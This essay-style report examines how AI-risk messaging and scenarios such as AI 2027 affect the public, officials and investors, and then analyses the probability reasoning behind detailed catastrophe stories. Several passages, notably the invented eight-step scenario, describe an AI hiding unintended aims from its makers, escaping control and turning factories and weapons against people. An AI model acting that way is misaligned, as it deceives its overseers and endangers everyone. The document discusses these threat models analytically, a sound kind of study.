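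Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three about children also did well, with scores close to one another. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the work, calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

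Because the method forces people to choose, it is good at ranking messages, but it cannot show how much any of them would achieve alone. Someone who always preferred the message about jobs might still have signed a petition about extinction if it had been the only one on offer. The researchers also relied on people's predictions of their own behaviour. Jobs came first in this test of what would make people act. But in Seismic's focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

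All 18 messages were brief statements, so the test barely covered stories. The closest to a story was one line in which somebody describes a helpful AI therapist that eventually made them doubt what was real. It did badly enough to pull down the average for the mental health messages, which would otherwise have been about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that vivid but "detached" storytelling does less than a plain statement of a tangible risk. That seems to conflict with the success of the victim stories in the earlier study, but one sentence gives a reader little to picture, and the 1,794 people in that study rated their concern, not their readiness to act.

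Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and respond poorly to things they cannot connect with their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the second reason makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to the public and easy to dismiss. They say they inferred all this from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence about AI. They also suggest that *The Day After* changed opinion on nuclear weapons, where stories about AI fail, because there were living memories of bombed cities. The surveys from 1983 found little change in opinions on policy, so the difference between the film and stories about AI may be smaller than they thought.

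A message that does worse than another in a direct comparison can still affect people who read only that message. The strongest experiments in this field are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025). They tested 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none.

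People who had read the catastrophic headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who had read nothing. The difference was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, it was weaker and could have been due to chance. The rating question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, which mixes possibility with probability. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions on likelihood and impact.

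The experiments mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, and they found no consistent sign of it. In the second experiment, the catastrophic headlines lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but the effect did not reappear in the third. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. They also rated the two as about equally serious if they happened, which is surprising because one of them is the end of humanity. Perhaps some participants could not imagine the worst case, or rated it as less serious because they thought it was unlikely.

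Hoes and Gilardi used headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines shown to each group differed only in content. The headlines reported that experts fear a catastrophe but didn't describe anyone going through one. The experiments are therefore good evidence about warnings in the news but only indirect evidence about stories.

### Predictions that sound like present harms

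Some people have already lost work to AI, so job loss is a present harm, but messages about it often predict much larger losses in the future. The example script in a test from Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) warned that AI would eliminate 75% of American jobs within five years. The firm, which advises Democrats, combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

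ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objected that the 75% figure has no credible empirical basis and is far from mainstream economists' estimates. ITIF is a Washington think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, but the objection does not depend on its politics. This kind of experiment measures how much a claim moves voters, and a false claim may move them as much as a true one. The script is also a short story about the future, in which mass unemployment and foreclosures are followed by a rescue plan. Listeners may find it easier to believe than a story about extinction because they know what losing a job is like.

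Forecasters who put a year on their story may hope that a near date will make people pay attention. In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested the effect of dates in forecasts about jobs on 2,440 American adults. Some read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a comparison group received no date. According to ScienceBlog, Menon and Zhang expected the near dates to increase demand for retraining programmes or a basic income. People accepted that automation might come a little sooner, but mostly did not change their minds about when it would affect them or what the government should do. UC Merced quoted Menon's conclusion that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". Menon and Zhang did not test a date for human extinction, which might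 alarm people more than a date for losing a job, or might be harder to believe.

### A real incident between the present and the future

Real events have drawn more attention than any of these messages. Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches and found that those for "AI extinction" stayed very low even during the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. When the press reported in August 2025 on the suicide of a 16-year-old who had talked to a chatbot, searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply and searches for "AI regulation" rose from near zero. Searches show curiosity, which can fade quickly, and a teenager's death is not direct evidence about extinction.

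The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to the subject, because it involved a real, though temporary, loss of control. The research firm Engagious was testing messages on AI risk at the time. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. Engagious ran one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August.

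The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. The new script covered present problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then the attack, and only then the possibility that AI could threaten humanity. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Many participants had not heard of the attack and were horrified, and they no longer dismissed warnings of future dangers as scaremongering.

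If this is right, a limited incident can lend credibility to a story about something much worse. But the evidence is thin. The summary leaves out the number of participants and their dial scores, and Engagious changed more than one thing between the rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged in the script that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Participants then mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thought the acknowledgement might have prompted this by giving people a familiar reference point. The attack was also in the news that summer, so some of the second groups may have arrived more worried than the first.

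Participants in the first round supported six proposed policies, such as government testing of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Campaigners who want those rules may therefore not need anyone to believe a story about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that pressure over jobs or children could lead to independent audits and safety testing before release, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit, however, that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots.

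Public opinion has probably changed since most of these tests. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, while 48% wanted to pause AI development. The poll came in the same week as many headlines about warnings from Anthropic employees, so the figures may fall again. If they last, researchers who repeat the 2024 experiments will be testing people who have already heard the message.

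### No test of a whole scenario

No published experiment appears to have compared people who read *AI 2027* in full with people who read something else. This is a serious gap, because none of the tested messages takes the reader through a long sequence of dated steps. Nor has anyone compared a catastrophe story with a plain argument that makes exactly the same claims, which would be needed to find out whether the story adds anything.

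The closest experiment, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked 42 people from an online discussion channel how likely four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China were. Before answering, about half of them had to imagine being the American president and learning that China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and would soon control the country's military. Those people may have thought cooperation more likely. But with about 21 people in each group, one or two unusual answers could have produced the difference, and the channel's members were not typical of the public. A larger trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered in June 2026, is due to show videos about AI to 1,500 people, but it concerns the labour market.

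A proper test of *AI 2027* would be affordable. Researchers need roughly 1,600 people in each of two groups to detect a difference of five percentage points on a question that divides people about equally (16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05²). Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a task they expected to take an hour. At that rate, two groups would cost about $53,000, and a third group that read a plain summary of the scenario's claims would add about $26,000.

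The choice of questions would matter as much as the number of people. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that personalised stories raised psychological closeness much more reliably than support for policies, so a researcher who asked only about concern could overestimate the scenario's effect. Participants would also need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and say when they expected AGI. Some would stop reading halfway, and the results should include them.

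## When officials and investors act on a story

A random sample of 3,000 readers of *AI 2027* would be unlikely to include anyone who could sign a treaty. A story that has little effect on the public might still change policy if the right official reads it. The evidence for this is a few cases in which a powerful person read or watched something and a government then took a related step.

These episodes are easy to misread because people usually start from the policy and look back for a story that came before it. Ronald Reagan watched films regularly at Camp David, but people write only about the ones that affected him. A story can also get credit for a decision that was coming anyway, so it matters what its audience already believed. It also matters whether officials checked the story before acting and whether they drew the lesson its makers intended.

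### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager accidentally hacks into the computer of NORAD, the military command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a world war. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, describes President Reagan's reaction to the film, using interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. Reagan watched it on 4 June, the night after it opened. A few days later, at a meeting about arms talks with advisers and 16 members of Congress, he put down his notes and described the plot in detail, while some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen.

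Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos and studies followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a classified directive, NSDD-145, on protecting telecommunications and computers. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) calls it the first White House policy directive on hacking.

The evidence that the film caused the directive is strong by the standards of such stories, because Kaplan links them through a question, an answer and a series of documents. Reagan also had the story checked before he acted. The answer came quickly because specialists had worried about the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a network that people used from unprotected locations. Vessey passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official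 who was a friend of Ware's and a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham knew that the NSA was breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and concluded that other countries could do the same to the United States. He became the main author of the directive.

Ware had also helped with the film. While writing the screenplay, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes visited him to ask whether a hacker could plausibly reach NORAD's computer by telephone. Ware, who had helped design the computer's software, told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. The film's warning and the Pentagon's confirmation of it to Reagan therefore both came partly from Ware. The warning was sound, but the two sources were less independent than they must have seemed to Reagan.

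Nobody can say how long the directive would have taken without the film. Government agencies were buying computers quickly and foreign spies were already breaking into them, so some policy would probably have come eventually, and the safest conclusion is that the film brought it forward. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the episode one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy, but it relies on Kaplan's research, so it is not independent confirmation. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan* also draws on Kaplan, but adds the recollections of the film's writers and of people who watched it with the president.

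In the film, the military has put a computer in charge of launching its missiles because human crews hesitated, and the computer cannot tell a simulated war from a real one. Reagan's directive, NSDD-145, dealt with how the boy broke into the computer, but not with whether a machine should control nuclear weapons. Congress then overrode much of the directive with a law sponsored by Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat. NSDD-145 had made the NSA responsible for the security of government, business and personal computers, although the agency was barred from spying on Americans.

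### Reagan and *The Day After*

Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David in October 1983, about six weeks before ABC broadcast it. He wrote in his diary that the film had greatly depressed him, and concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

Before he saw *The Day After*, Reagan had already said publicly, in 1982, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and in March 1983 he had called on scientists to invent defences against Soviet missiles. He took the film as a reason to continue the policies that its director, Nicholas Meyer, had hoped to discredit.

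Some admirers of the film give it some credit for the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of nuclear missiles, but Reagan signed the treaty four years after the film, and there are other explanations. In the autumn of 1983 he was also briefed on American plans for fighting a nuclear war, and he later learned how seriously a NATO exercise that November had alarmed Soviet leaders. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and he was much more willing to negotiate than his predecessors.

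Reagan watched *WarGames* and *The Day After* within about four months of each other, but only *WarGames* led to anything that historians can trace. One likely reason is that *WarGames* raised a factual question that Reagan could not answer but his staff could settle in a week, while *The Day After* gave them nothing similar to check.

### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a scientist who releases a genetically engineered virus in New York. Preston, a journalist known for his non-fiction about the Ebola virus, included factual passages on the history of biological weapons. President Bill Clinton read the novel and reportedly asked officials how realistic it was. In the spring of 1998 he met a group of scientists to discuss the threat, and that May he announced that the government would stockpile medicines and vaccines to protect civilians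 from a biological attack.

Clinton drew the lesson Preston intended, and asked experts about the danger before he announced the measures. But the evidence that the novel caused them is weaker than it is for *WarGames*. It comes mostly from what aides told journalists, and accounts differ on whom Clinton consulted and how alarmed he was. He had other reasons to worry. In 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, and investigators found that it had also tried to make biological weapons. Iraq admitted the same year that it had produced biological weapons. Clinton had issued a directive on terrorism in 1995, and in 1996 Congress began paying for American cities to train their emergency services for chemical and biological attacks.

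The novel may have made the subject more urgent for him, or affected which measures he chose first. A president who had just read about a made-to-order virus might be more interested in genetic engineering than one who had only read about Iraqi anthrax. But a policy on biological terrorism was under way before the book came out.

### Vance and *AI 2027*

Within a few weeks of the release of *AI 2027*, almost a million people had visited its website and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. The team also gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, and Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast and the show of Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. Far fewer people may have read the scenario than visited the website, since it is long and some visitors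 must have left after the first screen.

Vice-President JD Vance, who was responsible for much of the administration's work on AI, appears to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, interviewed him. Douthat's previous guest had been Kokotajlo (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). According to the transcript in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper, but he very likely meant *AI 2027*. The Irish Examiner wrote in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that he "appeared to reference" it.

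It is less clear what Vance thought of the scenario. The Croatian news site tportal, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that he had admitted reading it and being seriously worried by it all. In the transcript, he says "I'm worried about this stuff" just before he mentions the paper, at the end of a list of his own concerns: that teenagers will prefer chatbots to other people, that hackers will make bank accounts unsafe, and that AI will disrupt communications in space. He does not mention an AI with aims of its own.

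He also expected the economy to change slowly. As an example, he said there were more bank tellers than when cash machines arrived, though they did different work. Douthat pointed out that this was a slow forecast compared with the predictions other people were making. Someone persuaded by *AI 2027*, in which most researchers at the leading company have nothing useful to add by June 2027, would be unlikely to make that comparison.

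Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked, "if we take a pause, does the PRC [China] not take a pause". He said Americans might then end up enslaved to AI under Chinese control. He did not think the government was equipped to give moral leadership on AI, and hoped that Pope Leo would.

Supporters of the scenario can be encouraged that Vance gave a reasonable objection to a pause instead of laughing at the idea. An agreement that let both countries check on each other might answer that objection. In *AI #117*, the blogger thezvi praised Vance's remarks and concluded that people should write their essays, because someone like the vice-president might read them.

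The less encouraging reading is that Vance took the race with China from the story but not its warning about racing. In the ending where nearly everyone dies, the committee keeps using Agent-4 largely because China is close behind. Vance gave the same reason for doubting that America could stop.

He already thought that way before *AI 2027* was published. When he was running for vice-president in 2024, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, described him as treating factory jobs and military strength as parts of one national security problem. It quoted his support for subsidies to American chip makers as a way to "break our reliance on China". A reader with those views would probably notice the Chinese spies in the story before the misaligned AI.

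By September 2026 Vance was rejecting the scenario's central danger. After Coxon's warning and the appeals for regulation from AI executives, he told the *New York Post* that he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life. In the same interview, he said the gradual loss of privacy concerned him far more than robots killing people (Arvinte, 2026, *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea*). He called the companies' appeals for regulation a "Trojan horse" and suspected them of wanting protection from competition law (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

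Later that week he compared the executives to Victor Frankenstein. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." If they could no longer stop, he said, they should build a defence against it. Vance said he had read the scenario, but nobody has traced a decision of his to it. Sixteen months later he was using the Frankenstein story to put the responsibility on the companies.

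According to tportal, Kokotajlo told the *Washington Post* that a president will one day panic about AI, and that he hopes ideas such as Plan A will be part of public discussion by then. That resembles what happened after *WarGames*, when Latham already had an answer to Reagan's question. This hope is more modest than persuading a vice-president with a single document, and it does not depend on a story causing the panic.

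### The memo from 2028

Investors can act on a story within hours, and their trades show up in share prices. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, which it wrote with Alap Shah as a memo dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The dismissed workers spend less, so other companies earn less and cut more jobs.

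The memo describes an economic crisis rather than an AI catastrophe, but it resembles *AI 2027* in its dates, figures and causal chain. Unlike *AI 2027*, it uses real companies. Citrini Research called the delivery service DoorDash the "poster child" for businesses that AI would ruin, and attributed invented headlines to Bloomberg, including one about Mastercard's results in April 2027. Citrini wrote in the preface that the memo was "a scenario, not a prediction."

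On Monday many of those companies' shares fell. The table shows some of the day's falls and what else could explain them.

| Shares | Fall on 23 February | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.0% | New uncertainty about tariffs |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | General fear of AI competition |
| Visa, Mastercard, American Express | 4–7% | General fear of AI competition |
| Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler (software) | More than 9% | Weeks of selling in software shares |
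| IBM | 13.2% | A new tool from Anthropic that competes with part of its business |

IBM's fall was the largest, but it is the weakest evidence of the memo's influence. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* links it to Anthropic's announcement, the same day, of a tool for working with COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use on IBM's machines. The index's fall is not much better evidence. Newsmax's *'AI Doomsday' Report Sparks Job Loss Fears* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, noted that President Trump had just said he would raise a new global tariff to 15%.

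The fall in DoorDash's shares is better evidence that the memo moved prices. It came on the first trading day after the memo appeared, and neither tariffs nor a COBOL tool has much to do with delivering restaurant meals. One of the company's founders responded publicly that the ground was shifting and the industry would have to adapt. Still, Citrini Research had chosen companies that looked vulnerable to AI, and investors had been selling such companies for weeks. To isolate the memo's effect, someone would have to compare the companies it named with equally exposed companies it didn't name.

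A strategist quoted in Bloomberg's *Software, Payment Shares Sink After Citrini Post on AI Risks* found it remarkable that "a literal work of fiction" could make the market fall so sharply. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman recalled the 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened thousands of listeners even though its producers occasionally told them it was a drama. Both remarks suggest that investors overlooked the label on the Citrini post.

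Investors who sold may not have mistaken the memo for a prediction, since they could treat it as only one possible future and still have a reason to sell. Suppose DoorDash would lose 80% of its value in the memo's scenario. An investor who had never considered that scenario, and now gave it an 8% chance, would value the shares about 6.4% lower (0.8 × 0.08), close to the actual fall. Others may have sold only because they expected everyone else to. A portfolio manager who did not treat the memo as a prediction told Bloomberg that it still raised real concerns even if events turned out less dire, and would leave holders of these shares with "less conviction".

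An 8% chance might or might not have been reasonable, but a vivid story is a poor way to estimate it. Citrini Research said it was certain that some of its scenarios would not happen, but gave no probability for the rest. Investors had to estimate the probabilities themselves, on a day when, according to Bloomberg, they were already inclined to "shoot first, ask questions later".

Citrini Research wanted investors to prepare for unlikely disasters and to ask which of their holdings depended on assumptions that AI might overturn. Selling DoorDash shares was a crude way to apply that lesson. Shah, a co-author, told reporters he had expected a small reaction, according to Meduza's *Доклад исследовательской группы Citrini Research привел к падению фондовых индексов в США* (2026).

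The market might have fallen even if the memo had not been written as a story. In September 2026, after AI executives called openly for a slowdown, the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell 1%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). It had fallen 1.1% on the day after the memo. But investors had more reason to react to the executives, who could slow down their own companies, than to a research firm with no such power.

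Investors sold before anyone had checked the memo. Three days after the fall, Fortune (2026) reported that Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had compared the memo with current economic data and rejected its account. Reagan had waited a week for Vessey's answer and 15 months for a directive. An investor who waited that long for an analysis of DoorDash would have seen the price fall first, so even investors who doubted the memo had a reason to act before it was checked.

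## What a detailed story can show about how likely a catastrophe is

Citrini Research gave investors no probability for its 2028 crisis, so they had to work one out from a story. Readers of *AI 2027* have more time, but most of them have to do the same. Some will finish the scenario thinking that an AI catastrophe is likelier than they did when they began. A sceptic can argue that they have no good reason to:

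1. Something counts as evidence for a claim only if we would be more likely to see it if the claim were true than if it were false.
2. A skilled writer could produce a convincing story about an AI catastrophe whether the real risk was large or small.
3. The existence of a convincing story is therefore no evidence that the risk is large.
4. Extra detail makes a story feel more convincing while making its exact events less likely, so readers who go by the feeling will overestimate the risk.

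The definition of evidence is standard in probability theory, and experiments support the claim about detail. The argument depends mostly on the claim that a writer could produce the story whether or not a catastrophe is likely, and that claim is truer of some stories than of others.

### Why extra detail misleads

Two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, because whenever both happen, each one happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction rule and the common mistake of breaking it the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. When the description said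 only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made the mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman then tested forecasts by asking 245 students in April 1982 about events in the following year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and others the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. The table shows the average estimates (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers).

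| Outcome in 1983 | Cause added in the other version | Outcome alone | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| United States and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The figures on the right should be lower, since a flood can have many causes besides an earthquake. Tversky and Kahneman thought people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are. The answer to the easier question is high, and it raises their estimate for the pair. A reader of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake by deciding that an AI far cleverer than its makers would probably defeat them, then judging the whole story just as likely.

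Adding a cause does not always make an event seem likelier, and Karmarkar and Kupor found that it often had the opposite effect. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from their other experiments that a motive makes an act seem likelier when it explains the act well, is fairly likely in its own right and would not have occurred to people immediately. Good thriller writers look for motives of this kind. One of the experiments was about a businessman under investigation. Only 23% of people thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict, but 50% did when the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police.

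The forecasting results can be read more charitably, because different people answered the two versions and so nobody contradicted themselves. The version that mentioned an earthquake may have usefully reminded students that one is expected in California, and the students who gave the lower figure may have forgotten this. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment cannot establish which was wrong. A scenario might likewise alert readers to a possibility they had overlooked, or it might mislead them, and it would feel the same to them either way.

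The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins describes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. People asked how many women out of 100 like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, can see that the first group includes the second. This helps less with an AI catastrophe, because there are no 100 cases to count. A reader can still ask in how many of 100 imagined futures the story's ending occurs, and in how many of those it occurs just as the story describes.

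In an invented scenario, a company builds an AI that can do research. The AI speeds up its own improvement, acquires aims that nobody intended and hides them. Its makers miss the signs, the government lets it keep running, and the AI gains control of factories and weapons and uses them against people. Suppose each of these eight steps has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the chance of all eight is only about 17% (0.8^8 ≈ 0.17).

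The writer then adds two more steps, each 80% likely: a rival country steals a copy of the AI, and the theft persuades the government to keep the original running. The story feels more convincing because the government has a motive, but the chance that all ten steps happen falls to about 11% (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

The 80% figures are guesses, and small changes to them greatly change the result. At 70% a step, the eight-step story has about a 6% chance of happening, and at 90% it has about a 43% chance. Multiplying can also produce a figure that is too low if the chance of a later step is estimated without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Someone picturing today's world might give an AI a 2% chance of controlling weapons factories, but the chance after the six earlier steps could be far higher.

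### Many paths to the same end

The 11% is the chance of that story. The government might keep the AI running for other reasons, or the AI might escape without the government's permission, so the ending is just as likely as it was before the writer thought of the theft. A low chance for one path puts no upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe, as people who worry about AI often reply to critics of a single scenario.

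EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes two ways of modelling a disaster. In a conjunctive model, several conditions must all hold, so the disaster can be no more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. If there were five independent paths to an AI catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23% (1 − 0.95^5), so a critic who showed that each path was improbable would not have shown that the total risk was small.

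Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, warned against concentrating on the familiar story in which one research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. His chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, covers different ways an AI might become dangerously capable or gain autonomy, and scenarios with different numbers of AIs. Some of the capabilities he worries about could emerge well before superintelligence. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past the point of recovery. *AI 2027* is a story of the decisive kind, so even refuting it completely would provide little evidence against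 the accumulative kind.

Steven Novella gives a short version of the same reply in the New England Skeptical Society's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026). He calls the scenario unlikely but only one of many, and finds its basic elements individually plausible. He is right that other scenarios count. But each step of the invented eight-step story is plausible too, at 80%, and the chance of all eight happening is 17%.

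The reply is weaker when the paths share a step. Suppose every path requires an AI that can outwit the people checking it, and there is a 30% chance that anybody builds one. Then the total can't exceed 30%, however many paths there are. The five paths in the example were assumed to be independent, but real ones probably overlap. If they overlapped completely, the total would be 5% rather than 23%. EA Forum notes that both kinds of model are simplifications, since a disaster might require two conditions together or a third on its own.

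The choice of model can make catastrophe look likely or unlikely. The EA Forum contrasts a 2021 draft report, in which Joseph Carlsmith treats catastrophe from power-seeking AI as the result of several conditions that must all hold, with a 2022 essay, in which Nate Soares argues that any one of several conditions would be enough, so survival needs many things to go right. If survival required eight things, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival would be 17% and the chance of catastrophe 83%. The arithmetic is the same as in the invented story, so the two sides disagree about which outcome needs the long chain of steps. A story cannot settle that, because its writer has to pick one chain to describe.

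Tversky and Kahneman warned that using scenarios to estimate probabilities favours an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. Someone who has just read *AI 2027* may overlook other ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, but may also overlook the many small accidents, court orders and technical faults that could interrupt the one described.

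### Experts who imagined too many futures

The obvious remedy is to describe more scenarios, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested what happens when experts do. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected experts' predictions about politics and economics over almost 20 years. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the experts barely did better than someone who gave every possible answer the same probability. Tetlock found that "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and doubt grand theories, predicted better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

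In one exercise, some of the experts considered whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec might have seceded. When asked the simple question, they gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then split the outcomes into detailed sub-scenarios, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of hostility. The probabilities for these added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes. The detailed scenarios together covered exactly the same futures as the simple question, but each one seemed likelier when the experts considered it closely.

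Scaling the numbers back to 100% does not correct the error. An expert might at first give a break-up 25% and a united Canada 75%. After working through the scenarios, she gives the different kinds of break-up 75% in total and the different kinds of unity 83%, which makes 158%. Dividing by 1.58 puts the chance of a break-up at 47%, almost double her original figure, although she has learned nothing new about Canada. Collins reports that when Tetlock had the experts rescale their numbers, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

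Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* adds that Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy, in which the scenarios led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. Foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected. Tetlock wrote that, as vivid and plausible plots multiply, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

The evidence that the experts became inconsistent is stronger than the evidence that they became less accurate. Their probabilities added up to 158%, which is wrong whatever happened. Canada did not break up, but in 1995 Quebec voted to stay by only about one percentage point, so it was not unreasonable for an expert to think secession quite likely.

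This creates a difficulty for the many-paths reply. Its logic is sound, but someone who lists ten ways AI could end civilisation and gives each a modest 10% chance has made a catastrophe certain, unless the ten overlap. A safer method is to estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe first, then divide it among the paths, with a share for paths nobody has thought of. But the total then has to be estimated without using the paths.

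### Events that a writer chose

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky made a different objection to stories. He complained that more than half the time, when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They reasoned as if the events in these stories had happened somewhere, perhaps on another planet, and could serve as a historical example, though they did not believe the films were prophecies. When he mentioned building a very clever AI, they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

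A film's outcome isn't evidence in the way a historical outcome is, because the writer chose it, usually for the sake of the story. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that films don't show humankind suddenly going extinct without warning. He added that this may be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. People who learned about AI only from films would expect a long war that humans have a good chance of winning.

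Yudkowsky thought that correcting for such biases would not be enough, because a story cannot express uncertainty. He illustrated this with a parody in which a man enters an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A real story has to give him one weapon. If a plot contains 20 independent details, each with one equally likely alternative, the writer has picked one of about a million (2^20) combinations. Asking "Will the future be like *The Matrix*?" treats one such combination as worth debating, though nobody had any evidence that singled it out.

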